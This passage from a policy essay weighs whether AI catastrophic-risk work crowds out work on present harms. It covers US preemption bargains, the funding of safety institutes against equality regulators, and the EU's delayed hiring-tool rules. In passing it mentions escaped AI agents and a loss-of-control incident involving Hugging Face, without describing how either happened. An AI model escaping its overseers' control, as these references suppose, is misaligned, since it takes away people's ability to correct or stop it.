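The delay may not have hurt the safety community much. By late September the negotiators still had not agreed on a bill, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that this frustrated him. A July markup could have forced them to settle their differences sooner, or it could have collapsed.

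AI bills also compete with everything else on a committee's agenda, so a bill on biased hiring tools may lose its place to unrelated legislation as easily as to a bill on biological weapons. NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association, warned that a children's privacy bill might slip because Cruz's committee had other priorities, including college athletes' rights to profit from their names and images.

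Some bills fail for reasons that have little to do with time. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. On the 30th, Cruz blocked a bill from fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Such fast-track attempts take little of the Senate's time but usually fail if a single senator objects. Senators opposed bills from both agendas, and the bills were not competing with each other for a place on the calendar.

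Congress may have more time for AI from January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) adds that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

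That dispute could affect how much the two agendas compete. A single committee could examine a model's bias and its hacking ability together, but its chair could also fill the calendar with one subject. If existing committees keep their shares of AI policy, one can hold hearings on AI in hiring while another holds hearings on escaped AI agents. Lawmakers have also promised investigations of chip exports, surveillance and Elon Musk's Starlink, which will need some of the same investigators.

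### Preemption as the price of a safety law

Bargaining can put the two agendas in conflict even when Congress has plenty of time. Many technology companies and Republican legislators want one national set of AI rules in place of state laws. Supporters of a federal safety law can offer to preempt state laws in return for their support. Whether that hurts people who work on present harms depends on which state laws the bill displaces.

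Blackburn had seen this problem in 2025, when Republicans tried to add a pause on state AI laws to a budget bill. Axios (2025) reported that she rejected a compromise with Cruz because it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass federal protections for children and privacy before it blocked state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause.

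In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. In exchange for freezing state laws on AI development for three years, it would have increased federal regulation by requiring twice-yearly audits of frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

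Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The freeze would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). On a narrow reading, this would mostly have blocked frontier laws such as SB 53, along with AB 2013, California's law on training data. Colorado's law on automated decisions and New York City's law on hiring tools regulate how organisations use AI, so they might have survived.

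On a broader reading, the freeze would also have blocked state rules about bias inside a model. Suppose 50 hiring tools run on a general-purpose model that ranks women's CVs lower than men's. Colorado could still require employers to explain the tools' decisions to applicants, but it might not be able to make the developer test the model for bias or fix it until the three-year freeze ended. The federal audits wouldn't catch the bias either if they covered only catastrophic risk. Safety advocates would gain an audit law, while job applicants and artists would lose some state protection and get nothing in return.

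Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the July version of the FRONTIER Act, limited this problem. It would have set national standards for transparency, audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have stopped states from adding audit duties for catastrophic risk, but the people who would lose from that are mainly those who would benefit from the federal audits, so they can judge whether the exchange is worth it.

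| Proposal | Gain for catastrophic risk | State laws displaced |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Audits twice a year | Laws "targeting the development of AI models", for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Yearly audits, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers | Included new audit duties for catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Outside testing and a power to block dangerous models | No stronger state rules |
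| SAFE AI Act outline | Testing by government evaluators against federal standards | No stronger state rules |

The last two proposals would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. Colorado could keep its law, and California could require bias tests on top of the federal weapons tests. A member of Congress could therefore vote for protection against catastrophe without weakening protection for job applicants.

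A federal minimum offers less to companies that want a single set of rules, so it may win fewer votes. The July bill had Republican sponsors, but of the last two proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. Supporters of a safety law may therefore face pressure to offer preemption again. If they offer it, limiting it to the subjects that the federal law regulates would do the least damage to the other agenda.

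### Safety institutes and equality regulators

The British and American governments both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The size of the institute's budget relative to those of equality regulators differs greatly between the two countries.

| Body | Work | Approximate yearly funding |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing and research on advanced AI | £66 million (2025) |
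| UK Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality and human rights law of every kind | £17 million |
| US AI Safety Institute | Tests and voluntary standards | Up to $10 million (2024) |
| US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Job discrimination of every kind | $455 million (2024) |

In Britain, the AI institute gets almost four times as much funding as the equality regulator. In the United States, the employment regulator gets about 45 times as much as the country's AI institute did, but AI is a tiny part of its work. It received roughly 88,000 new discrimination charges in 2024, so its budget came to about $5,200 per charge. Investigating one complicated hiring tool could easily cost many times that.

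Britain's equality commission had about £70 million a year when it opened in 2007. Nearly all of the fall to £17 million came before the AI institute existed, so the institute didn't cause those cuts. But a government that could find £66 million for AI testing could presumably have found more for equality, so the comparison is still some evidence of its priorities. Britain's data-protection regulator, which also deals with automated decisions, gets most of its money from fees paid by organisations that handle personal data, so the institute's funding doesn't come out of that regulator's budget either.

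The institutes' mandates changed more clearly than their budgets. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. People who study bias lost a potential ally with rare access to unreleased models. But the government also gave the institute a team on criminal misuse, which covers present harms such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

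In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Protection from biased hiring tools was weakening at the same time. In January the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website, and in April President Trump had ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. These cases challenge practices that disadvantage a group, without requiring proof of intent, and an impact ratio of 0.6 is evidence for such a case.

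The federal government kept working on catastrophic AI risk while dropping much of its work on discrimination, but the first didn't cause the second. Trump objected to disparate-impact law itself, so closing the AI institute would not have changed his mind or restored the discrimination guidance.

Staff are easier to move between the agendas, particularly at agencies that deal with both. The Federal Trade Commission normally protects consumers from fraud and unfair business practices. In October 2026 it issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about their AI security incidents, and its chairman became a vice chair of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force (Lau and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lawyers who review documents about escaped agents have less time to investigate fraudulent chatbots. But showing that consumers lost out would require knowing which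 cases the commission delayed or dropped.

California's attorney general offers some evidence that one office can handle both present harms and catastrophic risk. His office and three other states took Meta to trial in August over harm to children. The case ended in a settlement of up to $17.1 billion with 52 attorneys general, according to the *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau et al., 2026). In November he sued OpenAI over its agents. Smaller offices may not be able to pursue both kinds of case.

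Advocacy groups face this choice too. In August, more than 50 public-interest organisations, including Public Citizen, urged Congress to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They chose to spend staff time on a loss-of-control incident, presumably because they thought it served their members. Critics who count only the resources that outsiders divert would miss this shift, and it would be odd to say the safety community took that time from them.

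### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union's delay looks more like a direct exchange. The EU postponed its rules for hiring and credit tools by 16 months, so rejected applicants are still waiting for protection. But it let the duties on developers of general-purpose models start on time, and the Commission can already fine a frontier developer.

The Commission invited experts to write the code of practice for general-purpose models, while CEN and CENELEC, European standards bodies outside the Commission, were responsible for the delayed standards for hiring tools. Writing the code may have occupied some experts who could have helped with the standards, but a virologist who advises on tests for biological weapons risks would have little to contribute to a committee on hiring data.

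Lobbying doesn't explain the difference very well either. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause on the main duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first but later proposed a delay for the high-risk rules. By then the rules for general-purpose models had taken effect, and stopping them would have been harder than postponing rules that nobody had to follow yet. The amending law also contained the ban on sexual deepfake systems, so legislators used the same negotiation to advance one protection against present harms and delay another.

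From now on, competition for staff is most likely at the EU's AI Office. It had a little over 125 employees in 2025, many of whom worked on research and innovation policy. The office supervises the developers of general-purpose models and helps prepare guidance on high-risk systems. If it moves lawyers from that guidance to its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, employers and vendors may get it late. National authorities will enforce most of the rules for hiring tools, so national governments would also have to pay for inspectors.

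The delay does the same harm whatever caused it. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10,000 people a year and the postponed rules would have prevented half of those rejections. A 16-month delay would then lead to about 6,700 wrongful rejections. These numbers are invented, but harm of this kind would justify giving the standards bodies more experts and a firm deadline. Moving the AI Office's weapons specialists to other work would do little to finish the standards.
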